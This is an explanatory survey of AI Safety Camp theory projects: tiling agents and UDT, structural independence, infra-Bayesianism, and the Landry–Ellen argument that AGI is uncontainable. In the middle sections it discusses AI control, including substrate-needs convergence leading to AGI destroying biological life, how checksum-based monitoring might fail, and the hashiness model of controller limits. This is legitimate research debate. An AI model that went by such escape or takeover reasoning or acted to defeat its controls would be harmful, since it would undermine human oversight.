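| Fine-Grained Fairness | Forcing yourself to do something is worth the same as only pretending to force yourself and then doing it anyway. |
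| Faith in Joint Argmax | The agent values "whatever my calculation picks as part of the best pair of actions" at least as highly as if it knew what that action was. |
| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that the other action that looks best by itself also belongs to the best pair. |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it need not know which actions this leads to. |

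A hypothetical robot at a workbench shows how they fit together. The robot will later have to turn left or right. It can charge its battery now, or solder its own circuits so that it is sure to turn right. Charging is worth 10 if the robot later turns right and 6 if it turns left. Merely pretending to solder is worth 7 if it turns right and 5 if it turns left.

Actually soldering is worth 7, the same as pretending to solder and then turning right, by Fine-Grained Fairness. If the robot expected to turn left by mistake, charging would be worth only 6, so it would solder. The other assumptions rule out this self-distrust. The best pair of actions is charging and then turning right, worth 10. The robot values charging and then doing "whatever my calculation picks" at 10 or more, by Faith in Joint Argmax. The robot is certain that this choice will also look best by itself when the time comes,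 and that it will do what looks best. Charging is therefore worth at least 10, so the robot has no reason to solder.

This meets the Vingean Principle in part. The robot trusts its later self because of what it knows about how it makes decisions, without needing to know that it will turn right. But Faith in Joint Argmax is a strong assumption. As Demski and colleagues acknowledge, it is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, so it almost violates the principle the theorem was meant to satisfy. Action Coordination still excludes cases like the two buttons by assumption. The agent also has to reason about its own probabilities in a way that no practical system could.

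The conclusion is also limited, because an agent with no strict preference for modifying itself might be indifferent and so might do it anyway. The theorem also doesn't depend on whether the agent's goals are good. If it applies, it applies equally to a harmful agent, which would have no reason to reform. Demski himself suspected, in his November 2024 call for team members, *Seeking Collaborators*, that researchers could settle this part of the subject without learning much about when humans should trust AI.

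A commenter there asked whether it would be easier to study systems with a fixed learning algorithm, which could become very capable without being able to redesign themselves completely. Demski replied that if we don't understand the algorithm, we can't rule out that it will produce agents inside the system with their own views on self-improvement. The commenter thought good enough guarantees would keep such agents contained, but agreed that several people should continue working on tiling.

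The last part of the paper is about agents with limited time to think. UDT relies on an agent's earliest beliefs, which may be almost arbitrary if the agent has not yet worked out the consequences of what it knows. The paper's partial answer is that an agent should use new information whenever ignoring it brings no advantage. Suppose that in counterfactual mugging the coin has an unknown bias, and you see some practice tosses first. If the predictor considers only what you would do after seeing those particular tosses, you should use them to estimate the bias, and pay unless the chance of heads is above 10/11. If he averages over all the practice tosses you might have seen, you should ignore them and pay. Nobody yet knows how to state this rule precisely for conclusions that an agent reaches only by thinking for longer.

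Two later papers relax some of the assumptions. Demski's *Communication & Trust* drops the separate class of self-modifying actions whose effects are certain, and instead gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's reasoning. He calls this an incremental improvement.

*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unsigned paper, lets the agent misjudge its future choice by up to ε. The theorem weakens by the same amount, so modifying itself can look better to the agent than leaving itself alone, but by at most ε. The paper also argues that a learning agent's average error shrinks towards zero under further conditions, such as enough exploration. This would be an advance on requiring perfect knowledge, but an average close to zero still allows occasional large errors, and a single one can do lasting harm if the modification is permanent.

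### Two coins and their XOR

Mayer's project was about independence, a basic idea in probability theory. Two quantities are independent if learning the value of one gives you no information about the other. This can happen because they have nothing to do with each other, or by numerical coincidence.

Suppose you toss two fair coins, A and B, and X is their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. Whether A lands heads or tails, B has a one-half probability of differing from it, so X is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Learning A therefore tells you nothing about X, although A helps to determine it.

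If B instead lands heads 70% of the time, the chance that the coins differ is 30% when A lands heads and 70% when A lands tails. X now depends on A, although the rule that produces X has not changed. X was independent of A only because B was exactly fair. But A and B remain independent of each other however biased they are.

Structural independence is the kind that survives such changes. The theory starts with a list of basic factors that vary independently, here the two coins. Each quantity has a history, the smallest set of factors that determines it. A's history is {A}, B's is {B}, and X's is {A, B}. Two quantities are structurally independent if their histories share no factors. So A and B are structurally independent, but A and X are not, because both their histories contain A.

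Suppose you learn that the coins match. Learning A now also tells you B, so the two are no longer independent. The theory handles this by adding a condition to the definition of a history. Given what you know, the factors inside the history must still be able to vary freely whatever values the factors outside it take. Matching coins can only be two heads or two tails, so A can't vary once B is fixed. The histories of A and B therefore both grow to {A, B} and now overlap.

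Mayer (2024), in *A Theory of Structural Independence*, states the central theorem for quantities with finitely many values. X and Y are independent given Z, in every probability distribution that keeps the basic factors independent, exactly when

H(X | Z = z) ∩ H(Y | Z = z) = ∅ for every value z,

where H is the history. In other words, if two histories overlap, it is always possible to change the probabilities of the factors in a way that makes the two quantities dependent. If they do not overlap, no such change can do so.

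The framework grew out of Garrabrant's work on finite factored sets, which was meant to improve on causal graphs. In a causal graph, arrows run from causes to effects, and a rule called d-separation determines which quantities must be independent. Researchers often infer the arrows from the independencies in their data, but this fails with fair coins. A, B and X are pairwise independent, which suggests a graph with no arrows. That graph would make all three jointly independent, but any two of them determine the third.

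Exact relationships like this are common when people describe the same thing at different levels of detail. For example, the pixels in a picture completely determine the position of an object in it. Structural independence applies to every quantity that can be calculated from the factors, including those not drawn as points in a graph. It also gives a notion of time, in which one quantity comes before another if its history is part of the other's. A and B both come before X in this sense.

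The original theory covered finitely many factors, each with finitely many values. Mayer's paper extends it to infinitely many factors and to continuous quantities such as temperature. The main difficulty is that any exact temperature usually has probability zero, so the usual formula for conditional probability would require dividing by zero. Mayer handles this by treating the history as a random set, which can differ from one outcome to the next.

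Histories can vary like this even with coins. Suppose one coin decides whether a screen shows the result of a second coin or a third. If you know which coin the first one selected, the history of the picture on the screen contains only that selected coin. Mayer's general version covers all such cases with a single definition, except for a set of outcomes with total probability zero.

Mayer hopes the framework will help researchers describe what a system is computing. He wants to find features such as modules, search processes and steering mechanisms, which are close to what Altair's team was trying to define as structure. The project's title, "Applications of Factored Space Models: Agents, Interventions and Efficient Inference", lists the areas where the team hoped to apply it.

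The theory is still far from being able to do this for a trained network. Someone first has to identify factors that vary independently, and the theorem provides no method for finding them. Histories also don't record how strong a connection is. In a typical neural network, almost every neuron depends at least slightly on almost every input, so nearly all the histories would overlap. The theory would then correctly imply that almost nothing is structurally independent, but it wouldn't reveal the modules researchers are looking for.

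### How the leads used their volunteers

Einar Urdshals, Tyler Tracy, Jasmina Nasufi, Mateusz Bagiński, Amaury Lorin and Alfred Harwood volunteered with Altair for a few hours a week. They explored earlier research, different kinds of environment and what words such as "model", "planning" and "heuristic" could mean mathematically. This is a sensible way to divide up a problem that still lacks definitions, because people can pursue several possible meanings at once and a dead end takes up only one person's time. But someone has to combine the results, and Altair wrote the main account himself, saying that further posts might follow. Dovetail's adoption of the problem shows that Altair continued the work, but it is weaker evidence about whether the six volunteers did.

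Demski spent most of his time on the camp teaching. He had announced that he was leaving the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-standing centre of agent foundations research, in August 2024, according to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* page. By November, he knew of nobody else who had worked on tiling and was still doing so. He said that many results and ideas had never been published, and that he wanted to teach a few people enough to make progress on the subject. He had no funding for the project when he advertised it.

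From mid-January to April 2025, Demski gave a weekly talk on his research and held a separate weekly session with each of his four students, Norman Hsia, Hanna Gabor, Roman Malov and Paul Rapoport. Some sessions were cancelled, according to AI Safety Camp, but he still held roughly 50 individual sessions. Few project leads could give that much attention to more than four people. Individual teaching suited the subject because much of what the students needed to learn existed only in Demski's head or in unpublished notes.

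Demski had drafted the paper in 2024 for ILIAD, a conference on the theory of alignment, and he later described it as both an input to the project and an output. All four students helped revise it. Hsia and Rapoport became co-authors, and the final version, dated 11 March 2025, thanks Gabor and Malov for their comments. An appendix includes an earlier form of the third theorem, with a note that the version in the main text is better. The students may have contributed to that improvement, but the paper does not record who did what. The basic approach to the theorem goes back to earlier work that Linda Linsefors, the camp's co-founder, did with Alex Mennen during an internship at MIRI.

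Demski also wanted to publish recordings of the talks so that others could learn the material. But he disliked listening to himself and found the editing difficult, so only two videos were online when he wrote *Understanding Trust: Project Update* in January 2026. By then he had decided to upload the rest almost unedited.

The group kept meeting after the camp ended. In *Understanding Trust: Overview Presentations*, a notice from April 2025, Demski wrote that most of the group planned to continue meeting every Thursday, and he invited newcomers to join. AI Safety Camp later named Hsia and Malov as the two students who still met with him regularly. Although they were only two of the four, this was a large change for a subject Demski had thought he was the only one left working on. In January 2026 the weekly meetings were still running and open to others, though his update did not say who attended.

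Demski has since continued to train people, and MATS lists him as a mentor affiliated with AFFINE. There he studies when one learning process with limited computing power should come to trust another, the question the camp paper left open.

Mayer's team was smaller and more specialised. AI Safety Camp lists only two other members, Dalcy Ku and someone identified only as Norman. Norman was probably Hsia, who would then have been on two demanding theory teams at once. If its members already know the field, a group like this can start on new mathematics sooner than one that first needs months of lectures. It is also much harder to see what the team achieved, because the camp reports only that the team made progress on the theory to help people design interpretable AI systems, and names no new theorem or working application.

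Mayer is the only author of *A Theory of Structural Independence*, which he released in December 2024, before the team started work. He shared it on LessWrong in July 2025, soon after the camp, but it was not a product of the team. LessWrong's *Finite Factored Sets* page lists a November 2023 post by him on an earlier version of the central theorem. The AI Safety Camp proposal was to extend and apply this existing theory, and there is no clear public evidence of how far the volunteers got.

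Of the three approaches, Demski's has the best evidence that it brought new people into a subject and kept some of them there. Demski himself may have contributed as much to this as the format did. He was already well known for his work on embedded agency, and people willing to spend ten unpaid hours a week on tiling theorems were probably committed to the field before they applied. He also kept the weekly meeting going after the camp ended, so his students could continue without finding a new group or problem.

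## Disputed theory: arguments that AGI cannot be kept safe, and theory without fixed formalism

The teams described so far hoped their theory would help make advanced AI safe, and most were looking for a single definition or theorem. Two other lines of camp work reject part of this approach. Forrest Landry, a systems theorist, and Remmelt Ellen, the camp's long-time organiser, argue that nobody can keep artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe in the long term. Sahil Kulshrestha and his colleagues want AI to produce new definitions and models for each situation, so that researchers don't have to settle on one fixed theory.

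### Substrate-needs convergence

AGI usually means AI that can do most of what people can do, but Landry and Ellen use the term more specifically. *Limits to Control*, a topic page that Ellen edited, defines AGI as machinery that keeps learning and maintains itself without needing humans or other living things. Parts wear out, so such a system would have to run its own mines, chemical plants and chip factories. The page counts such a system as safe if it leaves the environment within the range people can survive in.

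According to instrumental convergence, a familiar argument about AI risk, an AI with almost any goal has reason to acquire resources such as computing power, because they help it reach the goal. In *The convergent dynamic we missed*, Ellen describes a second process, substrate-needs convergence, which requires no plan or intention on the AI's part. (A system's substrate is the physical material it is made of.) AGI would consist of many parts that change as it learns new code and builds new hardware. Some changed parts will happen to affect their surroundings in ways that help the parts last longer or get copied, so they will become more common.

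Suppose there are 1,000 automated chip factories, and a software change makes one of them pollute more but expand by 10% a year instead of 5%. If new factories copy the software of the factory that built them, factories with the change will outnumber the rest by about 11 to 1 after 200 years. Nobody has to want pollution for this to happen. But an inspector who noticed the change in the first year could reverse it.

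Ellen thinks the result would be deadly because machines and living things need different conditions. Making chips involves temperatures above 1,400°C, and they run best when very cold, whereas people need to stay close to room temperature. Will Petillo (2024), in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, set out the whole argument in nine steps, with Ellen's help. In simpler words, they are:

1. No system can fully sense, predict and control the world around it.
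2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself will have effects it cannot foresee.
3. Some of its parts will therefore come to promote their own growth more than it intended.
4. Natural selection favours these parts over those that serve the original goals.
5. Stopping this would take more control than any system can have.
6. The parts that best meet their own needs gradually replace the rest.
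7. What artificial systems need is incompatible with biological life.
8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over living things.
9. AGI will therefore eventually destroy all biological life, whatever values it started with.

*Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to a series of posts on the theory, concludes that the only way to be safe from AGI is not to build it. Landry estimates that the process would take less than 500 years. Biological evolution took billions of years, but code copies almost instantly, machines can build new hardware in days or months, and AGI would start with working parts that selection could put to new uses.

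### Whether control must fail

The argument depends mainly on step 5. Petillo did not prove this step and claimed only that the argument was plausible, and Ellen agreed that it was the crux. Petillo's case for it concerns whether small errors average out or grow. In a gas, the random movements of the molecules average out, so you can predict the pressure without tracking each molecule. When three bodies orbit one another, however, a tiny error in measuring their positions grows until the prediction is useless. If AGI's effects on the world are more like the orbits, AGI could not keep track of them, however intelligent it was.

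But a system can often correct errors it could not have predicted, as a thermostat does. A commenter on Ellen's post suggested that an AI could run many copies of itself, which would check one another's software and switch off any copy that had changed. If the copies used a good 256-bit checksum, for example, they would miss a random change about once in 10^77 times.

Ellen replied that this works for individual bits but not for errors in what a neural network has learned, or for the combined effects of a machine economy. A checksum needs a correct version to compare with, and a system that keeps learning is supposed to change. He also argued that error correction removes only the harmful variants it can detect, so the rest survive and spread. These difficulties are real, but they show only that correction might fail. An AI could keep its goals and checking procedures fixed while the rest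 of it learned, or avoid projects whose effects it could not monitor.

Another critic pointed out that semiconductor factories have many faults, but people and machines notice and correct them before they build up and kill everyone there. Ellen replies that this works partly because factories need living workers, so the economy weeds out factories that are too dangerous to people. He argues that AGI would not need workers, so only its own controls would protect us. This is one of his better replies because it identifies a safeguard that would disappear, but it does not show that the remaining safeguards would be too weak.

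Friends of Ellen's in technical AI safety had objected that evolution is too slow and crude to defeat an intelligent designer. He answered in *Evolution is dumb and slow right* that evolution is a physical process, not confined to code running inside a machine. In *Some mistakes in thinking about AGI evolution and control* (2025), he added that evolution therefore acts through far more channels than a control system can watch. But he would also need to show that selection through the unwatched channels is strong enough to matter. In the factory example, the dirty software spreads because it doubles the growth rate. If its advantage were much smaller, it would spread far more slowly, and inspectors would have more time to catch it.

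Perhaps the most natural objection is that an AI that cared about people could discover the argument too. It could then move its factories to other planets, switch to a less harmful substrate, or spend a few decades improving the world and then shut itself down. Ellen replied that this assumes AGI could stay aligned, which he disputes. He also thought that AGI would be a population of parts, so even if most left Earth, selection would favour those that avoided the effort of leaving. But the AI would need to stay aligned only long enough to act. Landry's figure of 500 years is an upper limit, so it does not guarantee enough time, but neither he nor Ellen has shown that there would be too little.

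A commenter on Ellen's *The Control Problem* (2023) accepted that machines' physical needs might shape the distant future more than their original goals do. He thought this showed at most that the problem was unsolvable in practice, not logically impossible to solve. His example of lasting restraint was India's Hindu majority, which has never accepted killing cows for meat. Ellen thought such comparisons left out essential parts of the argument, but said that practical unsolvability would also be reason enough to restrict AI development. That may be true, but it is a much weaker claim. People would still have to weigh the size of the risk against other dangers and benefits, which a proof of impossibility would make unnecessary.

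Rice's theorem implies that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will ever do some particular thing, such as print the number 7. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses the theorem to prove that no algorithm can always certify in advance that a safety property will survive an AI's next change to itself. Supervising the AI with another AGI does not remove this limit. But some individual programs are easy to check. For example, a program that prints 3 and stops will never print 7. Similarly, the theorem leaves open whether any particular AI will become unsafe, and whether engineers can build one whose safety they can check.

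Outside the camp, researchers have also debated whether AI could evolve dangerously. The blog post *Is evolvable AI a threat?*, by prior probability, points to two 2026 papers in the journal *PNAS*. In April, Müller and colleagues warned of AI systems that copy themselves and evolve. In July, Maarten Boudry argued that such systems are not yet a Darwinian threat. The general concern is therefore respectable, though neither title goes as far as Landry's conclusion that extinction is certain.

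### The hashiness team

Part of the dispute was about whether Landry had proved anything. One critic looked through his writing, which draws on his own 517-page book of metaphysics, and found that it used words such as "proof" and "theorem" in unusual senses. The critic thought that people who claim a proof should present it in a standard form. Ellen answered that some fields accept formal proofs in other notations, but he and Landry replaced the word "proof" with "formal reasoning". Ellen also admitted that he should not have shared some of the posts, because they were unpolished and explained the reasoning poorly.

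The 2025 camp team set out to supply the missing mathematics. Ellen led the project, Landry supervised it, and Anders Sandberg, who has long worked on future technologies, directed the research. The other members were Thibaud Veron and Aybars Kocoglu. According to the call for applicants, *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability*, explaining the model to Sandberg had taken eight hours of conversation.

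Sandberg proposed a toy model in which one function represents the AGI and a second system is meant to keep that function's output acceptable. The functions vary in circuit complexity, the number of basic logical operations needed to compute them, and in how much they mix information, which the team called hashiness. A hash function mixes its input so thoroughly that changing one bit gives a completely different result. The team wanted to know how quickly the resources needed for control grow as hashiness and circuit complexity increase.

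A simple case shows why both matter. Suppose the AGI receives ten bits and its action is safe exactly when an even number of them are 1s. Half of the 1,024 possible inputs are safe, but changing any one bit makes a safe input unsafe and an unsafe one safe. A controller that judged each input by those one bit away would always be wrong, though it could judge every input correctly by counting the 1s. Control becomes hard only if there is no such shortcut, as with a good hash function, where the controller may have to repeat the AGI's whole calculation.

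The team hoped to construct a proof and draft at least one paper by April 2025. AI Safety Camp's summary of the edition describes the project as a first, exploratory step and reports no theorem. In June, Horizon Omega's *Limits to Control Workshop* listed a paper by Sandberg, Kocoglu and Veron as forthcoming, but it does not appear to have come out. At the workshop, Sandberg's talk on theoretical limits to control was subtitled "Do any of them actually tell us anything?", and Veron was due to present toy models.

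Even a theorem would not have settled the matter. The critic of Landry's writing expected one that was correct but only slightly relevant to AI, because its assumptions would be too strong. Ellen said the model was meant to work with conservative assumptions about how much an AGI scrambles information, but someone would still have to measure that scrambling in real systems. A controller could also allow only the actions it can verify and block the rest, without having to judge every possible action. This would make the AI less useful, perhaps too limited to sustain itself, but it would not show that control must fail.

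The organisers also asked applicants not to look for flaws until they understood the model, and admitted they could offer little evidence in advance that the effort was worthwhile. That advice is reasonable for learning a difficult argument, but it discourages sceptics from applying, so a team chosen this way needs outsiders to check its results. The organisers partly recognised this and invited people to work with Sandberg on verifying the mathematics.

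### Live theory and Autostructures

Earlier camp teams struggled to define goal-directedness, modularity and agent structure. Kulshrestha and his colleagues, who have brought versions of their work to the camp since 2024, suspect that some dangers, such as deception and the misuse of power, will never fit a fixed definition. They propose "live theory", in which researchers share informal ideas and an AI system turns them into the precise model each person or problem needs.

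Kulshrestha and Murray Buchanan led the 2025 project, Autostructures, which had 16 people. In its second phase, four groups worked on tools for causal loop diagrams, using a modelling program called CatColab. One group tried to extract formal structure from conversations, another to combine models from different fields, and another to build a wiki that would explain the same results differently to each reader. The fourth group made a prototype for modifying diagrams, which is the project's clearest example of going beyond fixed formalism.

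A causal loop diagram uses arrows to show which things increase or reduce others. In a diagram of a race between two AI companies, company A's progress makes company B more afraid of falling behind, so B spends more and progresses faster, which makes A spend more. Ordinary software can reverse every arrow without interpreting the words. The group wanted operations that depend on their meaning, such as adapting the diagram to two governments that keep their progress secret. The AI would have to work out that each government now reacts to rumours instead of its rival's actual progress, which it could not get from a general rule about arrows.

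The same example shows what could go wrong. If the AI deletes the arrow from one side's progress to the other's fear, the loop is broken and the race slows down. If it adds rumours instead, the race might speed up even when neither side is making progress. These versions could support opposite policies, and nothing in the original diagram shows which is right. A fixed theory has the advantage that everyone works from the same statement, so when one person finds a mistake, everyone can correct it. With Autostructures, people could still produce precise models when they need them and prove things about each one, but they would have to check each time that the AI had translated the idea correctly.

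A fair test would compare researchers using the tool with others who had the original diagram and an ordinary chatbot. The tool would pass if independent experts found the first group's models more accurate and members of that group could still find mistakes in one another's work. AI Safety Camp's summary describes the tools and the project's aims but reports no such comparison, so it is too early to say whether live theory improves on using AI to help write ordinary theories.

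Autostructures returned in 2026 as one of three camp projects from Groundless (2025), which described it as a way to use the period when AI is cheap and fast but only moderately intelligent. Its usefulness therefore depends partly on how long that period lasts. Another of the three, AI 2037, explored the claim that AI will keep struggling to have integrity even as it becomes more intelligent, and asked participants to help make specific bets and forecasts. These would give critics something to check, but both sides would still need to agree on a fixed definition of "integrity" to settle such a bet.

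### Choosing projects when the assumptions conflict

If Landry is right, much of the other theory at the camp cannot keep AGI safe in the long run. The organisers see disagreements this deep as a reason to admit both sides. The hashiness proposal quotes the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, who says that computer scientists normally check whether a problem is solvable before investing in a solution. Ellen also argued that the camp should look for thoughtful people on the edges of the field who might later become recognised researchers. He thinks prestigious mentors and publications can be a sign of merit, but people can also game them.

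When the camp was seeking donations, critics said it had too little quality control. One noted that only two of the papers the camp listed were from after 2021, and that neither had appeared at a top conference. The same critic asked why Ellen kept sharing writing that others had dismissed. Ellen replied that the camp had never aimed for prestigious publications, and that people should read its roughly 50 research outputs, including forum posts, and judge for themselves.

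The organisers have good reason to accept projects with unpopular conclusions, because a small team needs few resources and an outsider's argument may be right. The camp also lets people explore conflicting views. Petillo, for example, worked on SatisfIA's designs for safer agents and also wrote the clearest summary of the case that such designs cannot be enough. He said he was not taking a position on whether the argument was true, but that he had become less sceptical as he understood it better.

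The critics have a stronger case about how the camp judges evidence. A project can meet AISC's requirement of a plausible route to impact even if its central argument is unsound. Newcomers will find this hard to spot, and they may have only one spring to give to a project. The problem was worse in 2025 because Ellen was helping to run the camp while leading a project on an argument he had promoted for years. The organisers could reduce these risks without taking sides. They could have an outsider review any project an organiser leads, and ask to see the promised paper before hosting another team on the same argument.

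## Learning infra-Bayesianism online, 2021 to 2026

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in a series of LessWrong posts in August 2020. It is a mathematical theory of how to act well in a world that you cannot fully model, and it overlaps with the camp's projects on Newcomb's problem and on trust between agents. Few readers could follow the posts. Over the next six years, people tried to teach the theory online through a discussion event, exercises, videos, a course and a written introduction. Most of these attempts required participants only to learn the subject, so they can be judged by whether anyone learned it and whether any of those people went on to do research.

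### Sets of probabilities

An ordinary Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses and a prior, which gives each of them a weight. Every hypothesis assigns a probability to anything the agent might observe, and the agent moves weight towards the hypotheses that best predict what it observes. The agent's predictions eventually match what happens if one hypothesis on the list is true, but the theory guarantees very little if none is.

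In an interview with Daniel Filan (2021) for AXRP, his podcast on AI risk, Kosoy explained why the second case is the normal one. As in embedded agency, the agent is smaller than its world, which may contain other agents just as complicated. The agent cannot hold a perfect model of itself, because it could then look up what it was going to do and do something else. Brittany Gelb (2025) adds in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* that no prior can even treat every environment as possible.

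An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe part of an environment and leave the rest unspecified. For example, an agent might see an endless string of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0 and the odd-numbered bits follow no pattern that a computer could find. A Bayesian hypothesis has to give probabilities for the odd bits too, but an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be the set of all probability distributions in which the even bits are 0, with no restriction on the odd bits.

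The agent then needs a way to choose actions without knowing which distribution in the set is right. It values each action by its worst case:

value of an action = the lowest expected payoff under any distribution in the set.

An infra-Bayesian agent picks the action with the highest worst-case expected value, a rule economists call maximin. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7, and the agent can take a sure 0.45 or a free bet that pays 1 on heads. The bet's expected value could be as low as 0.3, so the agent takes the sure 0.45.

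| Option | If heads has a 30% chance | If 50% | If 70% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Bet on tails | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Half of each bet | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sure payment | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Someone who believes that heads has a 50% chance prefers the bet on heads to the sure payment, because the bet's expected value is 0.50 and the payment is 0.45. The infra-Bayesian prefers the sure payment, because the bet's expected value in the worst case is only 0.30. But if the infra-Bayesian can take half of the bet on heads and half of the bet on tails, it will, because together they return 0.50 whatever the coin's bias.

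The agent might also refuse to bet on either side at even odds. David Matolcsi, who wrote a mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism in 2023, thought this lets the agent avoid the series of losing bets that can trap agents with inconsistent preferences. The agent plans over the whole series and turns bets down when accepting them would leave it worse off than doing nothing.

### Is the agent too cautious?

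Matolcsi's *A very non technical introduction to infra bayesianism* describes an agent that imagines a malevolent deity, Murphy, controls its environment. Murphy wants the agent to lose as much as possible and can do anything the agent's hypothesis allows. This makes the theory sound paranoid. One LessWrong reader pointed out that in the worst case he would have a stroke in the next few seconds, but that he did not base his plans on that.

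Kosoy replied that the agent assumes the worst only within each hypothesis. It has a prior over many hypotheses, and one of them can put an upper limit on the chance of a stroke. The agent can learn that this hypothesis holds and plan accordingly. In her view, the agent is pessimistic only about what it cannot know.

In the coin example, a prior makes the agent less cautious. Suppose the agent gives half its weight to the hypothesis that the chance of heads lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and half to the hypothesis that it is exactly 0.65. The bet on heads is now worth 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.475, so the agent takes it over the sure 0.45.

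Hypotheses in which nothing the agent does matters have no effect on its choices. If the agent gives 5% weight to a meteor that makes every option worth 0, each option loses 5% of its value and their order stays the same. A meteor that leaves a few things worth doing can change the agent's choices. An agent that could not assign this meteor a probability might spend all its time saying goodbye to people. With only 5% weight on it, the agent would prepare in ways that take little effort, such as phoning its parents.

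Kosoy uses the worst case because it gives a guarantee. If the true environment satisfies one of the agent's hypotheses, and the agent can learn this, in the long run it will do at least as well as the worst case under that hypothesis. The hypothesis only has to state a true and useful property of the world, not describe it completely.

Matolcsi doubted that this requires much less of an agent in practice. He suspected that the hypotheses would have to be impossibly detailed to give useful guarantees. In the example of the bits, a hypothesis about the even ones is useless to an agent whose rewards depend on the odd ones. The reply about strokes has the same weakness, because it works only if the agent already has a hypothesis that limits the danger, and the theory does not supply one.

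### Updating without abandoning a plan

An agent also has to revise its beliefs when it learns something. Updating every distribution in the set separately, which is the obvious method, can make the agent abandon a plan it had good reason to adopt.

Suppose an agent is considering two distributions, A and B, and cannot say how likely either is to be right. A light turns red half the time under A and 1% of the time under B. If the light stays green, the agent gets 0.8. If it turns red, the agent chooses between a safe option worth 0.5 and a risky one worth 1 under A and 0 under B.

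| | Safe option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| Planning ahead, under A | 0.650 | 0.900 |
| Planning ahead, under B | 0.797 | 0.792 |
| Worst case when planning ahead | 0.650 | 0.792 |
| After a red light, under A | 0.5 | 1 |
| After a red light, under B | 0.5 | 0 |
| Worst case after a red light | 0.5 | 0 |

Before it sees the light, the agent plans to take the risky option. That option would hurt only under distribution B, where red lights are so rare that the expected loss is tiny. Once the agent sees a red light, updating each distribution separately discards how unlikely red was under B, so the agent switches to the safe option.

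Kosoy and Appel's beliefs therefore also include the probability each distribution assigned to what has just happened, and what the agent would have earned had something else happened. In the example, the agent values an option after a red light at 0.5 times its payoff plus 0.4 under A, and at 0.01 times its payoff plus 0.792 under B. These totals match those in the first two rows, so the agent sticks to its plan. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had found an equivalent rule in 1993, and Kosoy regards the link to reinforcement learning as her and Appel's main contribution.

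An agent like this pays in counterfactual mugging, the puzzle that Demski's camp team used to explain updateless decision theory, because it keeps track of the branch in which the coin fell the other way. Newcomb's problem also requires what Kosoy and Appel call the Nirvana trick. The agent's hypothesis allows the predictor to make any prediction, but assigns the agent an infinite reward if the prediction is wrong. The worst case is therefore a correct prediction, which gives the agent $1,000,000 if it takes only the opaque box and $1,000 if it takes both. It takes only the opaque box, a choice that the first camp team's exploring learners could never settle on.

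The agent never observes a wrong prediction, so nothing it sees can contradict the hypothesis, even though the infinite reward looks like cheating. Kosoy and Appel later replaced the infinite reward with an empty set of possible outcomes, a natural way to represent an impossible event. The result is the same because the worst case over an empty set is infinite by convention.

Some predictors still defeat the method. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second box only if he expects you to leave the $1,000 behind when you see that box full. Worst-case reasoning cannot rule out that he wrongly expects you to take both, leaves the second box empty and never learns of his mistake. The method works only when your choices in situations that have no chance of arising do not affect what happens, a condition that Kosoy and Appel call pseudocausality.

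### The podcast, the watch party and the job offer

LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* page, which collects writing on the subject, lists a reading time of 82 minutes for the first three posts and another 153 for their proofs. These times would hold only for someone who reads mathematics as fast as prose. Adam Shimi, from the camp's goal-directedness team, published a guide to the posts in January 2021. He left out many of the proofs and admitted that he might not have understood everything.

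Filan's interview came out on 10 March 2021, and LessWrong readers soon arranged a Zoom call about it, *Infra-Bayesianism with Vanessa Kosoy*. A participant's remark about the clocks changing suggests the call took place on 28 March. People listened to the podcast or read the transcript for half an hour, then talked for an hour and a half. The episode lasts more than an hour, so the organisers advised playing it at double speed. Participants didn't need to have read the posts, and one wrote that eight posts of mathematics were too scary to try.

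The participants collected their questions in a shared document and posted them under the announcement, where people who knew the theory answered them. This exchange is the best evidence of what anyone learned. One participant could not see why a Bayesian would have trouble with the string of bits, because they expected the shortest program that fit the data to always print 0 in the even places.

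Filan, who joined the discussion, disagreed, and the participant came to see why. After a thousand patternless bits in the odd places, any program that fits the data has to contain a list of them, and that list makes up most of its length. A program that prints 0 in the even places forever is then hardly shorter than one that prints 0 there up to now and 1 from now on. But another reply suggested that Solomonoff induction, the Bayesian method in question, could probably learn this pattern and would fail only on more general ones. The discussion did not settle whether the method can learn the pattern, which is the theory's standard example.

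There is no record of how many people joined the call. One participant mentioned being invited to MIRIxDiscord, an online chat group, in connection with the event, but what came of the invitation is unknown. Someone suggested a calendar link for the next event, but LessWrong's page lists no second event and no regular reading group on the theory.

A year later, the theory still had few readers. On 23 March 2022, Abram Demski posted *Job Offering*, an advertisement for someone to explain it. He thought the approach very promising, but several people had told him they had "bounced off" the existing posts, and he was tempted to call this a near-universal experience. He had worked carefully through the first three posts himself and still couldn't use the ideas with confidence in his own research. The job required an understanding of topology, measure theory and convex analysis, as well as good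 editing skills. The work would probably include writing new explanations from the ground up and helping with a textbook and exercises.

In *Infrabayesianism*, Morgan Rogers (2022) passed the advertisement on to an online community of category theorists the next day, saying that only a few people could follow some of the mathematics in AI safety. Replies on LessWrong suggested a wiki, a list of frequently asked questions and a self-contained article of 5 to 15 pages. One mathematician had given up on the posts because it was hard to tell whether they were worth the effort without already understanding them. This is a particular problem for people studying the theory alone because, unlike members of a camp team, they can't ask a project lead whether a difficult chapter matters before deciding to spend weeks on it.

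A reader later asked whether the advertisement had led to someone being hired who then produced something. The answer was "Yes", with no name or list of outputs.

### Exercises that rebuild the theory

Appel, who posts as Diffractor, had already been writing exercises. He thought people would remember the theory better if they reinvented it by solving problems. But he couldn't judge how hard the problems were until someone had worked through them, and few people had. He suggested releasing them one at a time for a group to work on together.

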